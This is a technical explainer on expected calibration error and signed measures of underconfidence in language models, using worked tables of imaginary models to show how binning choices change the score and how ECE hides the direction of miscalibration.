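# Expected calibration error and signed measures of underconfidence in language models

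## Confidence, accuracy and what it means for a model to be underconfident

A language model can give a probability that its answer is correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far these probabilities are, on average, from the rate at which the answers are correct. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), it is the most common measure of its kind in deep learning. Because ECE uses the absolute values of these differences, an overconfident model and an underconfident one can have the same ECE. Signed measures keep the plus or minus sign, which shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident.

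Confidence here means the probability, from 0 to 1, that a model gives to its own answer being correct. Accuracy is the share of its answers that are correct. A single answer is either right or wrong, so comparing confidence with accuracy takes many answers. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the psychological research up to that date, illustrates this with propositions that someone gives a probability of 0.7. If one such proposition turns out false, that doesn't show that the assessment was wrong, but if only 25 of 10,000 independent ones are true, something is wrong with the assessments.

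Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence. A model that is right on only 70% of those answers is overconfident, and one that is right on 95% is underconfident. Underconfidence is therefore a mismatch between confidence and accuracy, whatever the model's tone. A model that gives its answers 40% confidence and gets 40% of them right is calibrated, even though its confidence is low.

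### Getting a confidence out of a language model

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it, and the answer is called stated confidence. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write a probability beside each option of a multiple-choice question, and rescaled the numbers when they did not add up to 1. Stated confidence requires no access to a model's internals, so ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) could use it in *ConfidenceBench* on 15 leading models, including closed ones.

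Measuring confidence from token probabilities requires more access to the model. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words), and before each one it computes a probability for every token that could come next. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) gave models questions with four options and rescaled the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D to sum to one. The confidence was the rescaled probability of the letter the model chose. Short free-text answers have no option letters, so the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as the confidence.

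Sampled confidence is the share of a model's repeated replies that agree with the chosen answer. If the model answers the same question 20 times, with some randomness in how it picks its tokens, and 14 replies agree with the chosen answer, the confidence is 0.70. This method requires a way to decide when two differently worded replies give the same answer. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts this difficulty first among the complications of measuring confidence in free text. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) sorts the methods in much the same way and adds a fourth class, which looks for signs of uncertainty inside the network.

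These methods can give different numbers for the same answer, so a statement that a model is underconfident is incomplete unless it specifies which confidence is meant. The words "its own answer" in the definition matter too. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that six open models gave up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers presented as a user's.

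### Reading a reliability diagram

Suppose a model answers 1,000 trivia questions and states a confidence for each. The test is imaginary, with numbers that make the arithmetic easy.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 200 | 55% | 140 | 70% |
| 70–80% | 300 | 75% | 255 | 85% |
| 90–100% | 500 | 95% | 450 | 90% |

Each row is a bin, a group of answers whose confidence falls in the same range. A reliability diagram plots each bin as a dot, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. The diagonal marks perfect calibration, where accuracy equals confidence. Dots above it show underconfidence, because accuracy is higher than confidence, and dots below it show overconfidence. A dot's vertical distance from the diagonal is the size of the error. In the imaginary test, the first two dots sit 15 and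 10 points above the diagonal, and the third sits 5 points below it. The model's mean confidence over the whole test is 81% and its accuracy is 84.5%, so it is underconfident by 3.5 points, even though half of its answers fall in a bin where it is overconfident.

In such a plot, a dot that represents a dozen answers looks the same as one that represents five hundred. Sumler, Devlin and colleagues (2025) warn in *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* that bins with few answers can mislead. The left side of the plot is often empty because someone who picks the likeliest option should never be less than 50% confident when there are two options, or less than 25% confident when there are four.

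### A score from psychology

Psychologists were drawing these plots half a century ago and called them calibration curves. Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed the summary measures then in use, including a "mean absolute discrepancy score" from 1961 that is closely related to ECE, and noted that none of them could be used to distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

Subtracting the proportion of correct answers from mean confidence gives a signed measure, where a positive result means overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. Baranski and Petrusic (1994), in *The calibration and resolution of confidence in perceptual judgments*, credit this measure to a 1977 paper by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff. In *The Effects of Gender and Instructions on Calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1981) used it to score 71 people on 200 general-knowledge questions. Men and women both averaged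 +0.10, and all but five people were overconfident. As an example of underconfidence, Baranski and Petrusic cite a 1957 experiment in which people read briefly flashed words and were right more often than they thought.

The 1981 study also used two fictional people, Paul and Baruch, to explain calibration to some of its participants. Each answers 100 questions and gets 72 right. Paul is right on half of the answers he puts at 50% and all of those he puts at 100%, and he is equally well calibrated in between. Baruch is right on 60% of the answers he puts at 50% but only 80% of those he puts at 100%, so he is underconfident at one end and overconfident at the other. His mean confidence, calculated from the table, is 72%, so his signed score is exactly zero, the same as Paul's. The signed score gives the direction of the error over a whole test, but it can miss errors within the test that cancel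 each other out.

Language model researchers have since adopted the score. Michael and colleagues say they borrowed it from psychology because ECE does not show whether a model is over- or underconfident. Sumler and colleagues describe a signed version of ECE that instead subtracts confidence from accuracy, so a positive number means underconfidence. All signed figures below use the psychologists' order, confidence minus accuracy, so underconfidence is negative.

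### The probability of an event is a different thing

Everything so far concerns confidence in an answer that the model has picked. A model making a forecast doesn't pick an answer. It gives the probability of an event, such as rain tomorrow, which can sensibly be any number from 0 to 1. Lichtenstein and colleagues illustrated the same distinction with a question about absinthe. One can ask people whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur and how sure they are of their choice, or one can ask them only how probable it is that absinthe is a precious stone.

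When a forecaster states its confidence in an answer it has picked, a lower number always means more doubt. When it gives the probability of an event, doubt is greatest at 50%, and a forecast of 2% is as confident as one of 98%. An underconfident forecaster therefore gives probabilities that are too close to 50%. For example, events it puts at 70% happen 80% of the time, and events it puts at 30% happen 20% of the time. On a plot of how often events happen against their forecast probability, the first dot lies above the diagonal and the second below it. The rule that dots above the diagonal show underconfidence therefore holds only on the right half of the plot and is reversed on the left. Sumler and colleagues state the rule without this proviso, although the plots they describe for two-class problems show the probability of one fixed class, which can fall anywhere from 0 to 1. The signed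 score also fails to show the underconfidence, because the errors of −10 and +10 points cancel. One fix is to restate a 30% forecast as 70% confidence that the event will *not* happen, which puts both dots at the same point above the diagonal.

There is some evidence that language models hedge in this way. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared models' forecasts with prediction-market prices and found the models more cautious on a large majority of the events it examined, though this shows underconfidence only if the markets were well calibrated. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) gives more direct evidence, reporting that forecasts became more accurate after a correction that pushes them towards 0 or 1. But *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tested a fixed correction of this kind, which turns 70% into about 81% and 30% into about 19%, and found that it made the forecasts slightly worse, raising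 their Brier score (the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome) from 0.152 to 0.154. We therefore can't assume that a correction that helps one forecasting system will help another, and we have even less reason to assume it will improve a model's confidence in its own answers.

### Calibration is not discrimination

A model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the 30% of answers that are wrong.

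Discrimination, which psychologists call resolution, is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A model can have it without being calibrated. For example, a model might answer 90% of questions correctly, with 60% confidence in each right answer and 55% in each wrong one. A cut-off at 57% would separate the right answers from the wrong ones perfectly, but the model would still be underconfident by about 30 percentage points.

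The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports both AUROC and ECE for several open models, and a model can do better on one measure while doing worse on the other. Qwen3 4B, a small model from Alibaba, separated its right answers from its wrong ones somewhat better on the trivia questions of TriviaQA (AUROC 0.829) than on the school mathematics of GSM8K (0.773), but its calibration was worse on the trivia, with an ECE of 0.255 against 0.069. People can also improve on one without the other. When Baranski and Petrusic told participants after each trial of a hard task whether they had been right, resolution improved but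 calibration stayed the same.

If an underconfident model usually gives correct answers higher confidence than incorrect ones, raising its scores while preserving their order makes them useful. Shifting the scores doesn't help a model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer, because the scores would still all be the same.

### What underconfidence costs, and whether it is the safer error

People and programs act on a model's confidence, often by using a threshold. Say a company uses the model from the imaginary test and sends every answer with less than 80% confidence to a human reviewer. Half of the 1,000 answers go to review, and 395 of those 500 were right. The clearest waste is in the middle row of the table, where 300 answers were 85% accurate, above the company's threshold, but all go to review because the model's confidence in them was around 75%. Hu and colleagues describe similar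 waste in agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. They report that an underconfident agent uses outside tools for things it could have answered alone, which takes time and computing power.

When a person makes the final decision, a model's underconfidence can also lead them to reject a right answer and choose a wrong one. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to say which of three cities a photograph showed. Each participant made a first guess, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence score, and then decided. The AI was right 70% of the time for every group, but its average displayed confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third. With the calibrated AI, people's accuracy rose by 11.9 points over their first guesses. With the underconfident AI it rose by only 6.5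 points, because people more often rejected correct advice. The gain with the overconfident AI was 7.2 points, but with 42 people in each group, the difference between 6.5 and 7.2 is far too small to show which error is worse. Fewer than three in ten of those with the underconfident AI noticed the miscalibration. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants about the miscalibration and gave them feedback on each task. Most participants then recognised it, but they also came to trust the AI's predictions less and kept rejecting correct advice.

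Sumler and colleagues argue the opposite, that underconfidence is the safer error. They come to the question from target tracking, the estimation of a moving object's position from noisy measurements, where a tracker that puts too much confidence in its past data can drift away from the object. Their example for machine learning is a model that judges whether it is safe for a plane to land. They want a measure of calibration to penalise overconfidence more heavily because unwarranted certainty could be fatal in such a case, while unwarranted doubt is a nuisance. They accept that an underconfident model is overcautious and makes poor use of its data. Even so, the metric they propose gives a perfect score of zero to a two-class model that assigns 50% to each class every time.

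The two positions rest mainly on different assumptions about what happens after a low confidence score. A plane can usually go round and try again, so caution uses some extra fuel. In the photograph experiment, the alternative to the AI's advice was the participant's own guess, and caution led to fewer correct answers. One task with city photographs is limited evidence for a general rule, but it shows that underconfidence can be harmful.

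Developers can choose whether to push a model towards overconfidence or underconfidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, studied training in which a model's reward depends on both whether its answer is right and the confidence it states. They define a miscalibration penalty as the expected reward a model loses by stating a confidence *c* when its true chance of being right is *p*. With a reward built on the Brier score, the penalty is (*c* − *p*)², so overstating confidence by 10 points is penalised as much as understating it by 10 points. Other rewards in the study penalise one error more than the other, though stating the true chance still maximises expected reward. Models trained on these rewards tended to err in the direction with the smaller penalty.

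## How expected calibration error is computed

ECE starts from a list of answers, each with a confidence and a mark of 1 if it is correct or 0 if it is wrong. An evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the mean confidence and the accuracy of each bin, and takes the absolute difference between the two. Each difference counts in proportion to the number of answers in its bin, and ECE is the sum:

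ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |confₘ − accₘ|

Here *N* is the total number of answers, *n*ₘ is the number in bin *m*, and confₘ and accₘ are that bin's mean confidence and accuracy.

Another imaginary model, Model A, answers 1,000 questions, always with a confidence of 0.60, 0.80 or 0.95. Each of these values forms a bin.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Absolute difference | Share of answers | Contribution to ECE |
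|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 400 | 300 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.06 |
| 0.80 | 400 | 360 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 180 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.01 |

The contributions add up to an ECE of 0.11, so Model A's confidence differs from its accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points. The model is underconfident in the first two bins and overconfident in the third, but ECE doesn't show this because it uses the absolute value of each gap.

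The averaging within each bin has to come before the absolute value. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes ECE as an average of the differences between each answer's confidence and its correctness. Taken literally, that description would give Model A a score of 0.312 and would give 0.32 even to a perfectly calibrated model with 80% confidence in every answer. The paper's examples, however, follow the standard calculation, in which a model with 50% confidence in every answer scores zero if half of its answers are right.

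### Collecting confidence and correctness

Choices made before binning can change the ECE. In *STEER-ME*, Raman, Lundy and colleagues (2025) tested 27 language models on multiple-choice microeconomics questions and read confidence from the probabilities of the option letters. They warn that rescaling these probabilities to sum to one can make a model look overconfident. For example, if a model gives 0.7% to A, 0.1% each to B, C and D, and the remaining 99% to other tokens, rescaling turns the 0.7% into 70%. Raman and colleagues instead mixed the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution over the options, which would bring the confidence in this example down towards 25%. Neither method changes the chosen option, so the choice between them affects ECE but not accuracy.

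Measuring confidence by sampling also requires choosing how to group the responses. *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (2026) drew eight responses to each problem in MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, and grouped those whose final answers were mathematically equivalent. The largest group was counted as the model's answer, and its share of the eight responses as the model's confidence. Responses without a valid answer formed their own group, so a model that gave no valid answer in six of eight responses could be recorded as 75% confident and wrong.

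### The quantity that ECE estimates

ECE estimates a property of the model that no finite test can measure exactly:

E|P(correct | confidence) − confidence|

P(correct | confidence) is the probability that an answer with a given confidence is correct. E is the average over all the answers the model would give to questions of this kind, so more frequent confidence levels count for more. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applies the same definition to the confidence that reasoning models state in words.

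A token-probability confidence can take any value from 0 to 1, so a test might contain only one answer with a confidence of 0.8137, and the accuracy at that confidence would then be either 0 or 1. Binning avoids this problem by pooling answers with similar confidences. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, link the two formulas by writing the population quantity as an integral over confidence. With enough answers, ECE approaches a sum that approximates this integral using one strip for each bin. The approximation treats all the answers in a bin as if they had the same confidence and chance of being right, so it is only good when the bins are narrow.

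Underconfident and overconfident answers in a wide bin can cancel out, because ECE averages over the bin before taking the absolute value. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) points out that a poorly calibrated model can get an ECE near zero this way, and that an apparent improvement in calibration may only be more cancellation. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) reports ECEs that were too low for some combinations of model and dataset, even with 15 bins. The problem was most common with convolutional networks, a type of image classifier, because most of their confidences fell into one or two bins.

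Narrow bins, by contrast, contain few answers, so their accuracy varies by chance, which tends to push ECE upwards in small samples. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) interprets the first letter of ECE as "estimated", because the binned figure from one test is not an expectation in the mathematical sense.

### How the bins change the number

Merging two neighbouring bins never raises ECE. It leaves ECE unchanged if both bins err in the same direction and lowers it if they err in opposite directions, because the errors then partly cancel. Putting all of Model A's answers into one bin gives the lowest ECE of any grouping, 0.09, which is the difference between the model's overall mean confidence (0.75) and accuracy (0.84).

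Going from 15 bins to 10 moves the bin edges as well as merging bins, so the effect on ECE is hard to predict. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) computed ECE with both bin counts for several kinds of confidence on the same 842 questions. For stated confidence, ECE was 0.0366 with 15 bins and 0.0326 with 10. For a probe, which estimates confidence from a network's internal activity, it was 0.0500 with 15 bins and 0.0338 with 10. Stated confidence had the lower ECE both times, but the difference shrank from 0.0134 to 0.0012.

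The exact position of the bin edges matters most when many answers lie on them, as stated confidences often do. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a finding by Xiong and colleagues that stated confidences are mostly multiples of 5 and mostly fall between 80% and 100%. Ten bins of equal width have edges at 80% and 90%, within this range. In the version that Guo and colleagues use, each bin includes its upper edge and excludes its lower one, so answers at 85% and 90% share a bin, as do those at 95% and 100%. If each bin includes its lower edge instead, answers at 90% share a bin with those at 95% and 100%. Excluding the lower edge also leaves no bin for a confidence of exactly 0, which a model can easily state.

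This rule alone can change Model A's score. If five equal-width bins include their upper edges, the answers at 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95 fall into separate bins and ECE is 0.11. If the bins include their lower edges instead, the answers at 0.80 and 0.95 share a bin. These 600 answers have a mean confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.90, so they contribute 0.03 to ECE instead of 0.05, and ECE drops to 0.09.

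When confidence takes only a few values, an evaluator can avoid the problem by giving each value its own bin. *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* happens to do this with ten equal-width bins, because its confidences are multiples of one eighth and no two fall in the same bin. Confidences stated in multiples of 5% would need 21 bins, one for each value from 0% to 100%.

Another option is to put an equal number of answers in each bin and let the widths vary, as *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) does. This avoids nearly empty bins, which can distort equal-width results. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) attributes sharp jumps in its reliability diagrams to sparse low-confidence bins. According to *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), experiments have found that equal-count versions depend less on the number of bins.

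Equal-count bins handle ties badly, though. *AssertBench* (2025) sorts answers by confidence and cuts the list into groups of 50. If we cut Model A's list this way, its 200 answers at 0.95 form four bins, and an arbitrary order determines which answers go into each bin. If the four bins contain 50, 46, 43 and 41 correct answers, their average absolute difference is 0.075, up from 0.05 when the 200 answers were together. The first bin also looks underconfident, although its answers have the same confidence as the rest.

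Binning makes no difference to ECE when a model errs in the same direction in every bin. Nothing can cancel, so ECE equals the difference between overall confidence and overall accuracy. This probably explains why two versions of ECE nearly matched in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven language models, all of them overconfident. Standard ECE and an equal-count version agreed to three decimal places for six of the models and differed by 0.002 for the seventh. Binning matters much more for a model like Model A, which is underconfident at some levels and overconfident at others.

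### The top answer or every option

The calculation so far uses only the probability of the answer that the model chose. If a model gives four options 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, an all-class measure also checks whether options given 10% are right one time in ten. Static calibration error, from *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, computes a separate binned error for each class (in a multiple-choice test, each option) and averages the results. However, *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) found that a widely used implementation instead pools the probabilities of all classes before comparing them with outcomes, so the name can refer to either calculation.

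Binning whole sets of probabilities would be stricter still, but it takes far too much data. With four options and ten ranges for each probability, there are already more than 200 possible combinations. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason researchers commonly use only the top answer's probability.

Using only the top answer is also better than using all the options for telling whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. The probabilities of the options add up to 1, and exactly one option is correct, so the signed differences between probability and outcome add up to zero on every question. Their average over all options is therefore zero for any model, whatever its calibration.

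### Relatives of ECE

Several other measures start from the same differences between confidence and accuracy and combine them in another way.

| Measure | How it combines the differences | Model A |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | Average of absolute differences, weighted by bin size | 0.11 |
| Maximum calibration error | Largest absolute difference | 0.15 |
| Root-mean-square calibration error | Square root of the weighted average of squared differences | 0.116 |
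| Adaptive calibration error | Plain average of absolute differences over equal-count bins | 0.11 |

The adaptive figure assumes five bins of 200 answers, with the correct ones spread evenly among answers given with equal confidence. The original adaptive calibration error also averages over all classes, as the formula in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) shows.

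Maximum calibration error is meant for high-risk uses, where the worst bin matters more than the average one. It depends heavily on small bins. Guo and colleagues found an ECE of 0.44% but a maximum error of 19.36% for a network that reads house numbers in photographs. They also tested temperature scaling, which divides a model's logits (the raw scores behind its probabilities) by one fitted number. On a set of film reviews with five classes, it lowered ECE from 6.71% to 2.56% but raised the maximum error from 27.85% to 44.75%. They concluded that the maximum is very sensitive to the binning and less suited to small test sets.

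Root-mean-square error counts large differences more heavily, so with the same bins and weights it cannot be smaller than ECE. But Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, report an ECE of 0.317 and a root-mean-square error of 0.071 for one version of Gemma2-2B, a small Google model. The paper must use different bins or weights for the two measures, so readers can't compare them.

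Smooth calibration error estimates accuracy at each confidence without using bins. It draws on all the answers, giving more weight to those with similar confidence, and then averages the absolute differences between confidence and estimated accuracy. The data determine how wide a range of confidence the weighting covers, so there is no number of bins to choose. Berta and colleagues note that the result is a smoothed quantity, slightly different from the one ECE estimates.

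None of these measures shows whether a model is underconfident or overconfident. The root-mean-square version squares the differences and the others take absolute values, so reversing the sign of every difference for Model A would leave every figure in the table unchanged. The smoothed version loses the sign too, because it takes the absolute value after smoothing.

### From two-class classifiers to language models

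The usual citation for ECE is a 2015 conference paper by Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*. The same researchers had already introduced it, together with maximum calibration error, in a 2014 preprint, *Binary Classifier Calibration*. They used it with ten bins to compare methods for correcting the probabilities of two-class classifiers. Their definition does not specify whether the bins have equal widths or equal numbers of answers.

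Their ECE also differed slightly from today's because it compared the predicted probability of one fixed class, the "positive" one, with how often that class occurred. As with rain forecasts, a probability that is too low does not always mean underconfidence.

Guo and colleagues adapted ECE to assess a model's confidence in its own answer. Their classifiers had up to 1,000 classes, and for each input they kept only the class with the highest probability. They used 15 equal-width bins and made ECE their main measure. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the 110-layer ResNet had an ECE of 16.53%, against 4.85% for LeNet, a much older five-layer network. ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Reliability diagrams and a comparison of ResNet's average confidence with its accuracy showed that it was overconfident.

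A language model that predicts its next token is a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, so the same formula applies. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) used it on three single-token prediction tasks: a token at a random position in a text, the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and the letter of the correct option in an exam question. They took the probability of the most likely token as the model's confidence. Longer answers have no single token whose probability can serve this purpose, and researchers now often apply the formula to confidence that the model states or that they estimate by sampling answers.

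A citation is a poor guide to how someone computed an ECE, because some papers cite earlier work for a number of bins it didn't use. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* credits Naeini and colleagues with 15 bins, although they used 10. Zhu and colleagues and Ozaki and colleagues use 10 and cite Guo and colleagues as a precedent, although Guo and colleagues' results are for 15. In their tests of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models, ffrench-Constant and colleagues explicitly specify ten equal-width bins, warn that the results are sensitive to this choice, and add smoothed reliability diagrams.

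Recent work also reports the errors of individual bins, often still without a sign. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) plots the absolute error at each of five confidence levels. At the highest level, the error was 0.008 for GPT-5.2, 0.05 for Claude 4.5 Opus and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1. An error of 0.12 at that level is probably overconfidence, because accuracy cannot be far above a confidence that is already close to 1. At the middle levels, an error of the same size could be overconfidence or underconfidence.

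## What expected calibration error hides

A model that is underconfident by 10 percentage points at every confidence level has an ECE of 0.10, and so does a model that is overconfident by 10 points at every level. ECE therefore measures the size of a systematic miscalibration but not its direction. Berta and colleagues make the same point about calibration errors in general.

### Three models with the same score

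Suppose two more models, B and C, answer 1,000 questions with the same confidences as Model A. The three models differ only in how many answers they get right.

| Confidence | Answers | Model A correct | Model B correct | Model C correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 400 | 300 (75%) | 180 (45%) | 295 (73.75%) |
| 0.80 | 400 | 360 (90%) | 280 (70%) | 280 (70%) |
| 0.95 | 200 | 180 (90%) | 200 (100%) | 175 (87.5%) |
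| All | 1,000 | 840 (84%) | 660 (66%) | 750 (75%) |
| ECE | | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Model B has the same errors as Model A, but with the signs reversed. It is overconfident by 15 points at 0.60 and by 10 points at 0.80, and underconfident by 5 points at 0.95. Model C is underconfident by 13.75 points at 0.60, and overconfident by 10 points at 0.80 and by 7.5 points at 0.95. Its three bins contribute 0.055, 0.04 and 0.015 to ECE, which again add up to 0.11. All three models have a mean confidence of 75%. Over the whole test, Model A is underconfident by 9 points, Model B is overconfident by 9 points, and Model C has a net error of zero.

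These differences matter to anyone who acts on the confidences. Suppose a company accepts answers with at least 80% confidence and sends the rest to a human reviewer. For each model, it accepts 600 answers and sends 400 to the reviewer. With Model A, it accepts 60 wrong answers, and 300 of the reviewed answers were already right. With Model B, it accepts 120 wrong answers, but the reviewer has 220 errors to catch. With Model C, it accepts 145 wrong answers, the most of the three, although the model's overall confidence matches its overall accuracy.

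ECE can also hide a failed correction. If a developer raises every confidence by 20 points to fix 10 points of underconfidence, the model becomes overconfident by 10 points and its ECE doesn't change.

Real models can also have similar ECEs but opposite errors. Michael and colleagues told models a person's sex and current age, and asked them to predict the person's age at death and give the probability that the prediction would be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. They compared these probabilities with ones from US life tables. Claude Sonnet 4's ECE was 0.063 and GPT-4o's was 0.085. But Claude Sonnet 4 was underconfident on average, with a mean confidence of 49.8% when its predictions had a 54.0% chance of being right, while GPT-4o was overconfident, with a mean confidence of 59.8% when its predictions had a 54.5% chance.

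### An ECE of 0.21 that was all underconfidence

Nandakishore (2026), in *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor*, measured much greater underconfidence in a published model, Laya Typed-Decisions. The model has 421 million parameters and builds on ModernBERT-large, a network that processes text but doesn't generate it. Laya takes a description of a case, such as an invoice or a security alert, and a question with fixed options, then returns a probability for each option. It is a text classifier, so its results are weak evidence about chatbots.

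The test had 400 synthetic cases with five questions each. The model card, the documentation published with the model, listed an ECE of 0.213, and Nandakishore measured 0.214. Mean confidence was 0.553 and accuracy was 0.767. The model was underconfident in every non-empty bin, by 6.5 to 27.5 points.

ECE was 0.214 with 10, 15 or 20 equal-width bins, and also with equal-count bins, because no errors could cancel between bins. A uniformly overconfident model would produce the same agreement, so the agreement does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

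The model card told users to treat Laya's confidence as uncalibrated, without specifying whether it was too high or too low. Nandakishore reads this as a warning about overconfidence. A user who followed such a warning might raise the confidence threshold for accepting answers, which would be the wrong response here. On the half of the cases that Nandakishore kept for evaluation, a threshold of 0.70 already accepted only 18.8% of answers, and 99.5% of those were correct. A higher threshold would have sent even more correct answers to review while preventing almost no errors.

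Laya's own settings lower its confidence by dividing its logits by temperatures between 1.25 and 1.98. Nandakishore fitted a temperature on half of the cases and got 0.469, which raises confidence. On the other half, used for evaluation, this temperature cut ECE from 0.204 to 0.037.

In this test, Laya's answer counts as correct if it matches the label from another AI model, the teacher, which also supplied labels for Laya's training. The teacher makes mistakes, such as missing a duplicate invoice, and Laya may have learned to repeat them. If Laya's true accuracy is below 0.767, it is less underconfident than these figures suggest.

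### Why readers assume overconfidence

Past findings give good reason to expect overconfidence. Berta and colleagues trace machine-learning researchers' renewed interest in calibration to Guo and colleagues' finding that deep networks were systematically overconfident. According to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, miscalibrated modern networks are still usually overconfident. The models Michael and colleagues tested had an average stated confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time, although nearly all were underconfident on two of the six question sets.

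People who haven't read the research can still pick up the expectation that neural networks tend to be overconfident from software documentation. Ludwig's *Probability Calibration*, a help page for machine-learning software, describes many neural networks as overconfident by default and temperatures below 1 as "rarely needed", although Laya needed one.

Some researchers also present ECE itself as evidence of overconfidence. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MSQA*, tested models on questions about local culture in 11 language groups and reported ECEs, in percentage points, under the heading "Overconfidence". The evidence that the models were overconfident comes from their calibration curves, which show that most models were right on only 20–50% of the answers to which they gave more than 90% confidence. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*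 calls an absolute gap of 15 points a marker of overconfidence, in an example where accuracy is 10%. The label is right in this case, because confidence can't be below zero and so must be 25%. But if accuracy were 40%, the same confidence would produce the same gap, and the model would be underconfident.

If a paper reports accuracy alongside ECE, readers can sometimes work out the direction of the miscalibration. Confidence can't fall below 0 or rise above 1, so underconfidence can add at most the model's accuracy to ECE, and overconfidence can add at most its error rate. In Chen and colleagues' main results, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next answered 24.9% of questions correctly and had an ECE of 68.2 points. Underconfidence can account for at most 24.9 of those points, so at least 43.3 must come from overconfidence.

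Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had an ECE of 39.1 points. It was right on 67.9% of questions in the main results, so by the same arithmetic, overconfidence can account for at most 32.1 points. Either the model was underconfident on some answers, or its accuracy was lower when the researchers measured its calibration.

Assuming that calibration error reflects overconfidence is riskiest when a model scores very high on a test. If a model is 95% accurate and has an ECE of 0.11, overconfidence can account for at most 0.05 of that error, so underconfidence must account for at least 0.06.

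### Errors that cancel within a bin

Narrower bins reduce the cancellation of opposite errors within a bin by separating answers with different confidences, but they can't separate answers with the same confidence.

Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to all of its answers. Half of the questions are easy, and it gets 95% of them right. The other half are hard, and it gets 65% right. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so its ECE is zero, although it is underconfident by 15 points on the easy questions and overconfident by 15 points on the hard ones. Keeping the sign of the bin's gap doesn't reveal these errors, because the gap itself is zero. To find them, an evaluator has to group the questions by something other than confidence, such as difficulty. ECE computed separately for the easy and the hard questions is 0.15 for each.

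By the usual definition this model is perfectly calibrated, and for someone who asks an even mix of easy and hard questions, 80% is the right average. For someone who asks only hard questions, the model is badly overconfident. But grouping answers is only useful if someone can recognise the groups before knowing whether the answers are right. If we grouped answers by whether they were right, the model would look underconfident by 20 points on the right ones and overconfident by 80 points on the wrong ones. Any model that ever reports less than full confidence or makes a mistake would fail such a test.

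*Beyond calibration* (2022) uses the term grouping loss for the error that remains when a model's confidence is right on average but wrong for particular groups. Tests on image and text models showed that calibrated models could still have a large grouping loss. For ConvNeXt, an image classifier, it was larger than the calibration loss. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) also reports substantial grouping loss in language models, with different patterns for groups defined by popularity.

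### The search for hidden regimes

An evaluator may not know in advance which groups to compare. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) developed a method to search for regions of similar questions where a model is consistently underconfident or overconfident. They subtract confidence from correctness, so the signs below are the reverse of theirs.

The method first computes the error on each answer. At 80% confidence, the error is −0.2 if the answer is right and +0.8 if it is wrong. A single error is mostly chance, so the method averages the errors on similar questions. Its main task is to learn which questions to treat as similar.

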